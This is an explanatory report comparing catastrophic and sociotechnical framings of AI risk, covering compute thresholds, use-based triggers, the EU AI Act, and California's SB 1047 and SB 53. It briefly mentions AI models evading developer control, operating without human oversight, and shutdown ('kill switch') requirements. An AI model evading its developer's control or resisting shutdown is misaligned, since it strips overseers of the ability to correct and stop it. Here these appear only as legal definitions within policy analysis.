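# Catastrophic and sociotechnical framings of AI risk and the regulatory instruments each produces

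## Two ways of describing AI risk, and how to see them in a legal text

AI regulation consists of the statutes, executive orders, agency rules and technical standards that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how other organisations use it. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on AI legislation (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The media call all of these bills "AI legislation", although they cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue AI.

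Two descriptions of AI risk recur in these texts. The catastrophic framing describes it as rare, very large harm (mass casualties, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control) arising from highly capable models. The sociotechnical framing describes it as harm to people that arises from a system together with the institution and setting where it is used. A model is the trained program, and a system is the working product around it, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. A separate and harder question is whether the two framings also lead lawmakers to different instruments, meaning legal tools such as a reporting duty, an audit, a right of appeal or a damages claim.

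### The catastrophic framing

The best-known public text of the catastrophic framing is a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement contains no proposal, so readers cannot tell from it whether the signatories wanted a licence, a treaty or a research budget.

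The case for acting on catastrophic AI risk is that preparation has to come before the harm. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, pointed out that hardly anyone in the general public thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and said it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions for AI. Noam Kolt (2024) makes the argument in more legal terms in a law review article. Some harms are "black swans", events so unlikely that ordinary planning ignores them, but so harmful that ignoring them is a serious mistake. Kolt argues that market forces will probably not deal with such events, because the organisations building AI do not pay for harm that spreads across a whole society and so have little reason to install adequate safeguards. Regulators therefore have to prepare beforehand. One can add that a damages claim is a poor deterrent against a harm larger than any company's assets. Kolt's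 own examples are less extreme than extinction. They are automated systems that manipulate the information people see, distort social values and destabilise political institutions.

A regulator who wants to prevent something that has never happened has no accident records to use as evidence, and must decide what counts as a warning sign.

### The sociotechnical framing

The sociotechnical framing has a longer, official founding text, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. White House officials Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer announced it on 4 October 2022. The *Blueprint* starts from documented harms: patient-care systems that proved unsafe or biased, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities, and data collection that tracked people without their knowledge. It then sets out five principles, mostly addressed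 to "you". People should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, control over their data, notice and explanation when an automated system affects them, and, where appropriate, a human being to turn to instead.

Its principles apply to any automated system that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Technical sophistication is deliberately not a criterion, because fairly simple tools can do the same damage. The principles could therefore cover a spreadsheet formula that cuts off someone's benefits, but would not cover a very powerful model sitting unused on a server.

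In a notice called *About This Document*, the same office described the Blueprint as a non-binding white paper that created no enforceable rights. Senior officials told Axios in *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) that they expected enforcement to come sector by sector, with the health department looking at health care and the housing department at discrimination in housing prices.

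The strongest argument for this framing is that examining the model often doesn't reveal the harm. Margot Kaminski, a law professor, gives a well-known example in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). American health systems and insurers used an algorithm to pick out patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs, and its users treated high cost as a sign of high need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care, so relying on cost cut the number of Black patients flagged by more than half. A test of how well the model predicted costs might have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was using those predictions to measure need.

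Her other medical case, NarxCare, makes the point more strongly. The program scores patients' risk of a drug overdose. Its maker says that doctors and pharmacists keep the final decision on prescriptions. But most states require them to consult prescription databases and screening tools or risk losing their licences, and police use the databases to find doctors who prescribe too much. The software, the licensing rule and the police together lead a cautious doctor to refuse to prescribe, so a more accurate score would remove only part of the pressure.

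Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang generalise from cases like these in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They draw a comparison with Hurricane Katrina. The authorities responded to a broken levee by spending $14.5 billion on flood control, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, they argue, even well-run tests of a model cannot by themselves prevent harm when it is used. They also note the counterargument that a safeguard added when a company trains or releases a model can reduce many later misuses at once.

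### Where the two really differ

Plenty of people hold both views. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety calls it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, and the preamble to its statement, which DW quotes in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that the split should not exist. They define AI safety research as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is bias or terrorism. But they also give evidence that safety researchers often talk as though only catastrophes from future systems count, so the field is still some distance from the merger they want.

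The catastrophic framing often concerns large future harms and the sociotechnical framing smaller present ones, but the two sometimes address the same harm and differ over where to intervene. One example is the risk that AI helps someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply to a writer who thinks such dangers justify restricting what companies may release. They set out the drawbacks of such restrictions and discuss ways to make society more resilient through ordinary policy.

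Some people who worry about advanced AI also look beyond the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that controlling which systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows, and urges governments to also reduce the damage a given capability does once it has spread. Conversely, Mulligan and colleagues accept that developers might directly remove some of a model's ability to produce child sexual abuse material, a model-level remedy for a present harm.

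The two framings differ over where harm arises at least as much as over how large or distant it is. This matters in law because a duty has to fall on somebody. The developer is the natural choice if the danger comes from the model, but attention moves to the deployer if it comes from the setting, meaning the employer, bank or hospital that uses a system on or for other people.

### Choices every regulator faces

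Before choosing an instrument, a legislature has to decide whether the law should try to prevent harm or respond to it afterwards. With hiring software, for example, a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects because of a disability can sue for discrimination, or a regulator can require employers and vendors to test the tool beforehand. Kaminski collects the usual arguments for acting early: courts struggle to trace cause and effect through an opaque system, litigation is expensive, much of the harm is latent or spread thinly over many people, and one change to the design protects every applicant. The advantages of acting afterwards are that the injured person gets compensation and regulators learn from each case.

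A legislature must also decide who should bear the legal duties. Curl and Rozenshtein list seven kinds of actor, from chip designers through model developers to end users, and warn that interventions near the start of that chain are blunter. A rule about chips affects good and bad uses alike. They also raise an old principle from the economics of accidents, that the duty should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For hiring tools, it is not obvious who that is, because the vendor knows the software but only the employer can offer a disabled applicant another way to take the test.

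A public body can enforce the rule, or the statute can give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue under it themselves. According to Mulligan and colleagues, regulators lack the resources to evaluate companies' risk work directly and are only beginning to acquire the access and expertise. Private suits can also fail, because the US Supreme Court has made it harder for people with privacy complaints to show the kind of injury that lets a court hear their case.

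Kaminski mainly studies one combination of these choices, which she calls risk regulation. It tries to prevent or reduce harm from complex technologies, usually in advance and across a whole population. She compared five texts, including the EU's data protection law, the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act and a proposed federal statute in the United States, and found that they converge on a light version in which companies mostly assess and reduce their own risks.

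Risk regulation usually pays no compensation and gives injured people no legal proceeding of their own. It works well for toxic chemicals, because officials can set a permitted level, but badly for dignity or fairness, where any number conceals a political choice. It also tends to assume that people will use a technology once its problems are fixed, so the option of not using it at all gets little attention. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of American food law, took the opposite approach and in effect banned additives that research showed might cause cancer.

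These gaps are a particular problem for the sociotechnical framing, since nearly all the texts she studied focused on bias and rights. The draft AI Act gave people affected by AI systems no individual rights, which she calls "odd for a law aimed in large part at protecting human rights". She had argued for parts of risk regulation herself, and she wants lawmakers to consider individual rights and liability alongside it.

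She also observes that instruments with the same name may have little in common, which is useful to know when comparing statutes. "Impact assessment" can mean a study that an agency publishes for debate before a project starts, as in American environmental law. It can also mean a weaker form of licensing, in which a company certifies itself and a regulator may check later, or an internal company routine that no outsider sees.

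### Six questions to ask of a text

Names and preambles are therefore poor guides to a law's framing. It is safer to ask six questions of each text: which harm it names, what triggers it, who bears the duty, what the duty is, who holds rights and who enforces it. The trigger is the fact that brings a developer, model or use under the law. Two invented clauses show how the questions work.

Clause A: "To prevent mass casualties, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations shall, before release, file with the AI Safety Office a plan for stopping the model from helping anyone cause them. The Office may fine a company that does not file."

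Clause B: "To protect job applicants from unfair or unexplained rejection, an employer that uses an automated system to reject an applicant shall say so, give the main reasons and, on request, have a person reconsider. An applicant may sue an employer that fails to do this."

| Question | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm does it name? | Mass casualties | Unfair or unexplained rejection |
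| What triggers it? | Amount of computation used in training | Use of a system to reject an applicant |
| Who bears the duty? | The developer | The employer, as deployer |
| What is the duty? | File a prevention plan before release | Give notice and reasons; reconsider on request |
| Who holds rights? | Nobody | The rejected applicant |
| Who enforces? | A public office, by fines | The applicant, in court |

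The clauses differ in every row, but they did not have to. A drafter could give the victims in clause A a right to sue, or replace the lawsuit in clause B with yearly inspections of employers by a labour agency, without changing the harm in the first row. If real statutes differ in the same way as these two clauses, the pattern needs an explanation.

### Why a match does not prove a cause

A framing may have produced the instrument that resembles it, but the resemblance is weak evidence of this. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) took one manifesto-style text from each of three groups (people who fear extinction, people who want faster AI development, and critics of AI's present harms) and looked for the same assumptions in government policy. They found some, for instance in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which uses the scale of computation as a sign of danger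 by setting a threshold of 10^26 operations. They say they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel.

Lobbying alone could produce a match between a law's framing of risk and the instrument it uses. A company may well prefer writing a safety plan to facing lawsuits. If so, it will lobby for the plan whichever harm the preamble mentions.

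Older law may also explain why a legal text contains a particular instrument, and Kaminski's work makes this explanation hard to dismiss. The draft EU AI Act took its mechanisms from product safety law, and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, grew out of its earlier work on cybersecurity. A European text might contain product-style certification under either framing because European officials already knew how to run it. The choice of instrument can also shape the framing. Once lawmakers have adopted risk regulation, they start to describe discrimination as a risk to manage across a population rather than as a wrong done to someone.

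Constitutions rule out some regulatory instruments or make them vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) start from a concern with catastrophic risk and examine two strong measures, licences for models and secrecy rules for AI research. They find that the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law significantly limit what the US government can do. So if an American statute doesn't require a licence, its drafters may have thought the danger was small, or they may have expected courts to strike the requirement down.

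Legislatures also copy one another. Curl and Rozenshtein report that after Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, other states produced variations, including a Virginia bill that the governor vetoed and an Illinois law on hiring. Counting such laws as independent cases can make the link between framing and instrument look stronger than it is, because the later ones may be imitations of the first.

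Some comparisons remove part of the doubt. The best is within a single text that contains both framings, because the legislature, its constitutional powers and the date are the same throughout. The EU AI Act, for example, places some duties on providers of general-purpose models and separate duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems. If the instruments differ between those parts, the EU's powers are unlikely to be the reason, although each part may have borrowed from a different older law. Comparing two laws passed by the same legislature, one for each framing, is nearly as good. The constitution and most of the lobbyists stay the same, but the sponsors and committees change.

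The remaining comparison is between successive governments in the same country. The legal powers and agencies carry over while the official description of AI changes, so one can see which instruments survive. In the United States, Oldenburg and Papyshev see a marked turn in 2025 towards the language of speed and national rivalry. Yet Mulligan and colleagues point out that the Trump administration reissued Biden-era guidance requiring federal agencies to manage the risks of AI uses that affect people's rights and safety. New governments also change staff, budgets and priorities, so a rule may disappear for many reasons. Its survival is more informative, because it evidently could stay in force without the old framing.

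## What brings a developer or a system under the law: computing power or use

A company has duties under a law only if it meets the law's trigger. AI statutes mostly rely on two triggers. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other is the system's intended use, such as choosing whom to hire. The new American state laws on catastrophic risk use training compute. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act use both triggers, with a different set of duties for each trigger.

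### Why lawmakers count operations

A legislature worried about catastrophe would like to regulate dangerous capability, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, and testing it afterwards is slow and open to dispute. A developer does know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to plan and pay for the run in advance.

Scaling laws describe an empirical pattern in which a model's performance improves, fairly predictably, as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call these laws the bedrock of the legal thresholds. However, scaling laws only connect compute to general performance. It is a further assumption, though a plausible one, that a model with better general performance is also better at helping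 someone build a weapon.

For an ordinary language model, two numbers give a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, another four. Now take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

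6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The example model's training compute, 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the model would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and California's after about 42 trillion. Meta reported a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25, for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

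Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, takes about as much compute per token as a model that uses all of its 50 billion parameters. A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed each chip sustains. By that method, 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the example run in about 65 days.

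Developers calculate the computing power used in training themselves, and no official measures it independently. Under the EU Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the law's threshold.

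California and the EU also count compute differently. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU counts cumulative compute, which according to the Act's recitals includes the generation of synthetic training data. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the same model can have a larger total under EU law than under California law. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model, so a firm that lightly adapts another company's frontier model appears to stay outside the law.

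### The thresholds side by side

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in a 2023 federal executive order, since revoked, and American states have kept it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). South Korea's Act, in force since January 2026, lets the government set the compute threshold by decree.

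| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue condition | Use trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, for general-purpose models | None | Listed uses (Annex III); safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | None |
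| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, with further conditions | None for the safety duties; revenue is one test of whether a foreign company needs a Korean representative | "High-impact" uses, including hiring, lending, health care and energy |

The three American rows are closer to one decision copied twice than to three independent judgements about where danger begins.

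In these states, a company above the compute line has some duties regardless of size, and more if it and its affiliates took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue doesn't measure danger, and a start-up with billions in investment but no sales could train a model above 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties. The revenue threshold is meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings at the head of SB 53. Bargaining also played a part. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in an analysis of the bill, listed a higher revenue figure among several changes that narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns.

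An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had used the model's cost instead of the company's income. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, with a separate test for expensive fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether the law should be based on the number and cost of computations at all, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

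### A CV-ranking tool that no compute threshold catches

Suppose a software company trains a small model to rank job applications. The model has 10 million parameters and is trained on a billion tokens of old CVs and hiring decisions. By the formula, training takes 6 × 10^16 operations. The EU's threshold is more than 160 million times higher, so even a model a thousand times larger would fall far below it.

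The tool falls under the EU's other trigger. Annex III of the AI Act lists areas in which an AI system is high-risk because of its purpose, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the list whatever its size, and a simple statistical model used this way is covered if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. South Korea's list of high-impact uses also includes hiring. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination similarly imposed duties depending on whether a system helped to make a "consequential decision".

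In Europe, by contrast, the 400-billion-parameter model comes under the rules for models with systemic risk even if no employer uses it, but it isn't high-risk under Annex III until somebody gives it one of the listed purposes. If a recruitment company builds a hiring product on it, both sets of rules apply. The model's developer has duties because training it took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the recruitment company because it supplies a hiring system, and the employers who buy the product because they use it on applicants.

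### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the start date for the general-purpose model rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the general-purpose model rules have applied since August 2025, and officials have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

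| Part of the EU AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | Unchanged |
| Systems with a listed use, such as hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay may last much longer than sixteen months for the CV-ranking tool. A high-risk system on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union has clarified that this exemption also covers every later copy of the same type and model. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027 and never changes the design, it could keep selling the tool to private employers without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities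 must comply by 2 August 2030.

The official reasons for delaying the use-based rules are that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that have to supervise the rules. A use-based regime needs inspectors in every member state who know about hiring, credit, schools and much else, whereas one office in Brussels supervises the few dozen models above 10^25. This difference between the triggers would exist whatever lawmakers thought of the harms, so the delay does not by itself show that Europe takes catastrophic risk more seriously than discrimination.

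Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned AI systems in the EU that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of training compute. A provider breaches it by supplying a system made to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

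### What a compute threshold misses

A developer can also use compute after training, by running the finished model for longer on a problem or by having it try the problem many times and keeping the best answer. The computation that happens when somebody uses a model is called inference. No threshold in force includes inference by a model's users.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) shows how large the gap could be, using a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations, well below every threshold in the table, would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually reduces the training compute needed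 by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate a reduction by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, with 100,000 to a million times more inference.

Ord notes that many techniques stop benefiting from extra inference beyond some point, although he saw laboratories quickly pushing that point further out. Inference also costs money for each question, so using more of it is an expensive way to run a chatbot for millions of people. But someone planning an attack may need good answers to only a few questions, and could afford to pay a great deal for each.

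Inference is one of four gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos find in the thresholds. They worked mainly from the 2023 executive order and the EU Act, and later laws have addressed some of their points. For instance, they worried that fine-tuning might not count and proposed including it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. California and Illinois now count all of it. Model reuse is harder to deal with. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this kind of reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 operations from scratch might then need 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. They also describe model expansion, where a developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting again, and estimate that it saves 20% to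 76% of the compute.

Ord sees a problem in principle with adding inference to the total. Thresholds are meant "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and the amount of inference depends on the user, so the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. He suggests a second, lower threshold (perhaps 10^24) for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

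### A fixed number and a moving frontier

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none known above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the figures at about 30 and 2 by April 2025. They forecast, with 90% intervals, 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). To get these figures, they projected the total compute that companies will use for AI and assumed that 40% of it goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

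Kumar and Manning point out that the forecast differs from the number of regulated models, because it includes models that companies offer only in China, for example, and leaves out firms that modify someone else's model and might acquire duties that way. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that other analysts also forecast an increase, from only a handful of models above 10^26 today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

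The number of models above a compute threshold matters more under some laws than others. Eighty models above 10^26 operations could come from a dozen companies, and the revenue condition in the American state laws would exempt the smaller companies from the heavier duties. The EU has no revenue condition and its threshold is ten times lower, so its AI Office has more reason to worry about the workload.

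Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. By their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That solves the regulator's staffing problem, but it could exclude a model that is still dangerous just because a competitor has trained a bigger one. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

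Somebody therefore has to keep adjusting the threshold, and the laws give that job to different people. The European Commission can change it through secondary legislation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page states that the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Only the legislature can then make the change, though an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make it. Crowell & Moring report that a recent federal order on voluntary measures for frontier models contains no figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

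### Is a threshold only a first filter?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) summarises her argument as saying that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that training compute leaves out what happens when people use a model. At the time, the American threshold applied to no known model. Her point about use has become stronger, since companies now routinely sell models that reason at length before they answer. Three states have nonetheless passed laws based on the threshold she criticised.

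Compute thresholds are usually defended as a first filter, which nobody should expect to be precise. Pistillo and Villalobos describe them as a simple, clean and imprecise way to pre-select models for closer attention. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise call compute the common initial metric for deciding which models need more scrutiny. Ansari, who is more critical, thinks thresholds are useful as a pre-screen but not as a whole regime.

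This defence works well when the filter lets through a large but harmless model, because the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and the later assessment shows that there is little to worry about. It is much weaker against the loopholes, which keep dangerous models out of the process altogether, so no later test can catch them.

The defence of compute as only a starting point also fits the European law better than the American ones. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, passing 10^25 operations creates a presumption, and the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. In California and Illinois, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model. Officials there cannot bring in a smaller model, however capable, and the statutes only encourage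 developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

Regulating inference directly would be one way to fill the gap. Ansari reviewed twenty techniques for monitoring or controlling models in use and found that the commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Inspecting individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy, unlike counting operations in a training run.

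### How use-based triggers go wrong

A trigger based on use avoids most of the problems with one based on computing power. It does not go out of date when engineers find a way to train with less computing power, and developers cannot escape it with a clever training method. Its weaknesses lie in the wording of the law.

AI inside a regulated product can be high-risk under European Union law if it is a "safety component". In the Omnibus, the Union admitted that its original definition of the term was not clear enough for companies to apply and risked covering too much. Under the new definition, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency do not have a safety function. In a hospital infusion pump, software that stops an overdose clearly qualifies,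 and software that predicts when to reorder supplies probably doesn't. The status of software that adjusts the flow rate for the patient's comfort could be disputed, because a bad enough failure might injure someone.

Rules based on a system's purpose are hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no fixed purpose. An employer can paste a hundred CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best ten. Under the EU Act, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. This rule formally covers such uses, but it could give a small employer the duties of a manufacturer for a product it did not build and cannot inspect. The employer may not realise it has taken on those duties.

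Companies also classify their own systems. A provider whose system falls in a listed area may conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and the high-risk rules then do not apply. The provider must document this assessment before selling the system, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry, removing, among other things, the provider's short summary of why the system meets the condition for exemption. Outsiders can still see that a company has exempted its system and which of the Act's conditions it relies on. The CV-ranking tool could not be exempted this way, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

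Both triggers depend on what the company reports about itself. A false compute figure is easier to expose than a false description of use, because it can be checked against chips, electricity bills and training records. Whether a tool only prepares a decision or in effect makes it is a matter of judgement, and the tool's developer has an interest in the answer.

### Whether the trigger follows the framing

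The American states' frontier laws closely match the catastrophic framing. They use compute to decide who is covered, and they define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Context matters only after that, for example when the definition excludes harm from lawful federal activity or from information that is already public.

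None of the laws in the table relies on compute to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs or credit, since a model need not be large to cause such harm. The American health-care algorithm that overlooked Black patients, for example, only predicted costs. Size could still matter where thousands of employers rely on the same model and share its biases. Raman and colleagues' first draft of recommended thresholds for frontier models covered only misuse of dangerous capabilities, but they later added discrimination. The EU Act also partly covers discrimination, since its definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may therefore have to consider discrimination as well as biological weapons.

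The European and Korean lists of uses include some in which a failure could be disastrous. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity and in road traffic management. South Korea's high-impact uses include nuclear facilities and drinking water. A program that controls a power grid could cause many deaths even if its model were no larger than the CV-ranking tool's. No compute threshold would apply to such a program, but the EU's use-based rules will apply from December 2027.

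## Duties on makers of the largest models: safety plans, incident reports and powers to stop a model

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have barred developers of the largest AI models from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both concern catastrophes, so a change of framing cannot explain why SB 53 requires so much less of companies.

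### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and tampering, write a safety and security protocol, and build the means to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

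The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting, with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for much beyond training and testing.

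Each developer would have written its own protocol, but a court could have found it inadequate. The bill required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and a judge could have compared a company's protocol with those of rivals that had similarly powerful models. Following a weak protocol exactly would not have been a complete defence. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

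The bill's shutdown provision, which the press called a "kill switch", would have required a developer to be able to stop the training of its model and every copy under its control. The developer's protocol would have had to set out when it would do so. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction but could not have ordered a shutdown directly. If a company had published its model for anyone to download, the duty would not have extended to other people's copies. Because shutting down a model could itself do damage, developers would also have had to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure.

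For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on compute would have risked a penalty of $20 million for the first violation and $60 million after that, plus damages.

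### Newsom's objection about the setting of use

Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would instead apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. Newsom was using the sociotechnical argument about where harm arises to oppose a bill about catastrophes.

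The argument is good for systems with a fixed job, because a huge model that summarises meeting notes is less worrying than a small one that controls a ventilator. The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models, because the same model that summarises one customer's notes can answer another customer's questions about pathogens.

Newsom also objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A legislature could fix this problem without considering the setting in which a model is used, for instance by testing what models can do. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he did not reject the catastrophic framing, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

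Despite Newsom's objection about settings, SB 53 also does not consider the setting in which a model is used, so it covers a large model that does basic office work, as SB 1047 would have. It drops SB 1047's release ban, compulsory audits and required shutdown capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan also departed from SB 1047's controversial provisions on developer liability. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The changes fit the opposing companies' worries better than they fit Newsom's objection, although that doesn't prove that lobbying decided the matter.

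### SB 53's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, only if a model contributes in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

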